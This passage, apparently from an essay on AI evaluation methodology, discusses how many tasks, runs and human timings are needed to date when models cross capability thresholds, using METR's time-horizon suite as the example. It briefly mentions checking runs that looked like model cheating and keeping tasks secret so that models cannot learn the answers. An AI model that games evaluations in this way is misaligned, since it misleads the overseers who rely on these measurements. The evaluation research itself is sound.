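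Adding 58 tasks to the total improved the precision of the other models' estimates much less. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed about as wide as before, because tasks of eight hours or more provide little information about models that fail almost all of them. GPT-5's interval moved up but did not narrow.

The new tasks also changed what the suite measured. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Adding items reduces item-sampling error in the usual way only if the new items come from the same pool as the old ones. A tester should therefore define that pool before writing more items, or the larger test may give a precise date for a different threshold.

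Running old models on the new items shows how far the two versions differ, but this isn't always possible. METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models. The other 19 were no longer available, needed major changes to their scaffold, or were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend.

### Why the difficulty of the items matters

An item helps date a crossing only if models near the threshold sometimes pass it and sometimes fail it. Suppose every candidate model solves 50 items of a 100-item test, and the other 50 are of suitable difficulty. The easy items add 50 points to every score and halve the slope, from 30 to 15 points a year. They add no noise, so the standard error with one run per item also falls, but only from 5.0 to 3.5 points. The error in the date therefore rises from 2.0 to 2.8 months, the same as for a test with only the 50 harder items.

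An item becomes less useful for estimating a time horizon as its length moves away from that horizon, and we can calculate how quickly. On a logistic curve with a known steepness, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The table shows this for a model with a 12-hour horizon and the steepness b = 0.7 used in the first section.

| Task length | Chance of success | Information, compared with a 12-hour task |
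|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 100% |
| 3 hours | 80% | 63% |
| 45 minutes | 94% | 22% |
| 11 minutes | 99% | 6% |
| 3 minutes | 99.6% | 1% |

By this measure, a hundred 3-minute tasks provide about as much information as one or two 12-hour tasks. METR's suite includes 66 very short tasks, which were essential for measuring GPT-2 but are nearly irrelevant to a model with a 12-hour horizon. Leaving them out changes METR's estimates by less than 10%.

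Tasks longer than the horizon are as informative as shorter ones. For a 12-hour horizon, a 48-hour task would be as informative as a 3-hour task, but METR's suite has none above 30 hours. The suite can show where a strong model begins to fail, but not how its success rate continues to fall as tasks get longer. This is why METR labels estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and more runs or more half-hour tasks wouldn't make them reliable.

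Critics object that the result depends entirely on a few long tasks. When the suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, one additional success raised the success rate in that group by 7 percentage points. With 31 tasks, it raises the rate by 3 points, which is still a lot. One of the time horizon's main researchers accepts that the size of the original suite had become a problem (METR). He still defends the long-term slope because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so the objection applies mainly to dates for the newest models.

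Adding tasks of the right length doesn't always make the estimated horizon precise. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so a model's success rate barely changes between those lengths. A small error in the success rate can then move the estimated horizon from one end of the range to the other. More tasks in this range reduce the error in the success rate, but the error in the horizon can stay large because it is roughly the error in the success rate divided by the slope of success rate against task length, which is close to zero here.

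Measuring high reliability takes even more items. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, so a single band would need more tasks than METR's whole suite contains. Kaur gives a similar number, 299 attempts, for a 1% limit. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were impossible to solve, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

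### What makes items expensive

Timing people on the tasks is a large part of the cost of a time-horizon suite. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that 140 skilled people made 563 attempts at 189 tasks in 78 families for HCAST, the collection that provides most of METR's tasks. Not all attempts are usable. For the original time-horizon study, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, even though they paid bonuses for success and speed. They also recorded participants' screens and audio to prevent cheating.

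At that rate, getting three usable times for a 40-hour task would take nearly five attempts, or up to 190 hours of skilled work. At an assumed $100 an hour, timing one task would cost up to $19,000, and timing 31 such tasks almost $600,000. The cost also rises as models improve, because each doubling of the horizon requires tasks that take people twice as long.

METR has saved money by estimating the length of most long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have lengths based on measured human times. METR calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single human attempt. Averaging four successful attempts would reduce the factor for human attempts to about 1.7.

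*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including uncertainty in the human task times widened the models' intervals by 14%, so a width of 2.1 doublings would become 2.4. That calculation treats timing errors as partly independent, so they average out over many tasks. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At 131 days per doubling, that would move a crossing date by 157 days, and adding tasks timed in the same way wouldn't reduce the shift.

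METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, but someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, the horizons rose by 28–47%, which would make the corresponding dates 47 to 73 days earlier. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one possible bias remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would appear too short, and the doubling time would also change.

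Secrecy adds to the expense of hazard items. Even in METR's software suite, only 34 of the 228 tasks are public, because models might otherwise learn the answers in training. To test an open-weight model, METR has to find a hosting company that promises not to keep any data. A question about making a pathogen more transmissible needs stronger protection, because the correct answer may itself be dangerous. Fewer people can then write or check the items, so wrong answer keys are harder to find.

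Long runs also require human labour. The roughly 1,000 runs of a METR evaluation should take about a day, but the software breaks and METR has to restart runs or repair tasks. Several people then check the runs that looked like cheating and agree on any changes to the scores. A suite of 1,000 tasks with six runs each would need about six times as many runs, and the checking would grow with them.

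Models can also saturate a test before its authors finish adding harder items. METR introduced its current suite at the end of January 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the suite "nearly saturated", and in May METR added its warning about estimates above 16 hours. Longer tasks were not added until the November update, according to Newsroom America. A developer that needs a date for a distant threshold therefore has to commission difficult items long before any model can solve them.

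### When to stop

The time between releases limits how precisely even a perfect test can date a crossing. If leading models come out seven weeks apart, the tester can correct for the average delay between the trend line's crossing and the next release, but the delay still varies with a standard deviation of 7/√12 weeks, or about two weeks.

Once the noise floor reaches half a month, adding items reduces the total error only slightly. With evenly spread chances of success and unlimited runs, increasing the number of items from 100 to 228 reduces the two errors combined from 1.2 to 0.9 months. Increasing it from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces them only from 0.59 to 0.53 months, or by about two days.

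The number of items needed to lower the floor to half a month depends mostly on the pace of progress. This table assumes independent items, unlimited runs and a new leader every seven weeks.

| Slope, points a year | Items needed, chances spread evenly | Items needed, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,600 | 16,700 |
| 30 | 620 | 1,850 |
| 120 | 40 | 120 |

If progress is 120 points a year, a test of ordinary size is good enough, and the money for hundreds of extra items would be better spent on checking the answer keys or searching for stronger setups. If progress is 10 points a year, no developer is likely to write enough hazard items, so the date will stay uncertain by months. Correlation between items in the same family raises the number of items needed in both cases. With three items per family and a correlation of 0.5, that number doubles.

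A test with 620 items would also identify the first model to cross a threshold much more reliably. With unlimited runs, its standard error is 1.2 points, or about two weeks of progress at 30 points a year. If one model has a true score of 48% and the next has 52%, both would score on the correct side of a 50% threshold about nine times in ten.

Time horizons are further from this limit. Claude Opus 4.5's interval implies a standard error of 70 days if the time horizon doubles every 131 days. If the error falls with the square root of the number of long tasks, reducing it to two weeks would take about 760 tasks of eight hours or more, instead of 31. With a doubling time of 89 days, it would take about 350 such tasks. Three human attempts at each of the 760 tasks would take more than nine years of one person's working time, even if every attempt succeeded in eight hours.

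Usually another error will dominate sooner. If the choice of prompt moves scores by 3 points, it causes an error of 1.2 months at 30 points a year. Under the stopping rule, the tester would then stop enlarging the test when the test's own error falls to 0.6 months, which takes about 550 items with four runs each. Before writing that many items, the tester should spread the four runs over four different prompts to halve the prompt error. If all the items share an error, such as one from a biased grader or a systematic mistake in human times, the tester needs to correct the grader or the times.
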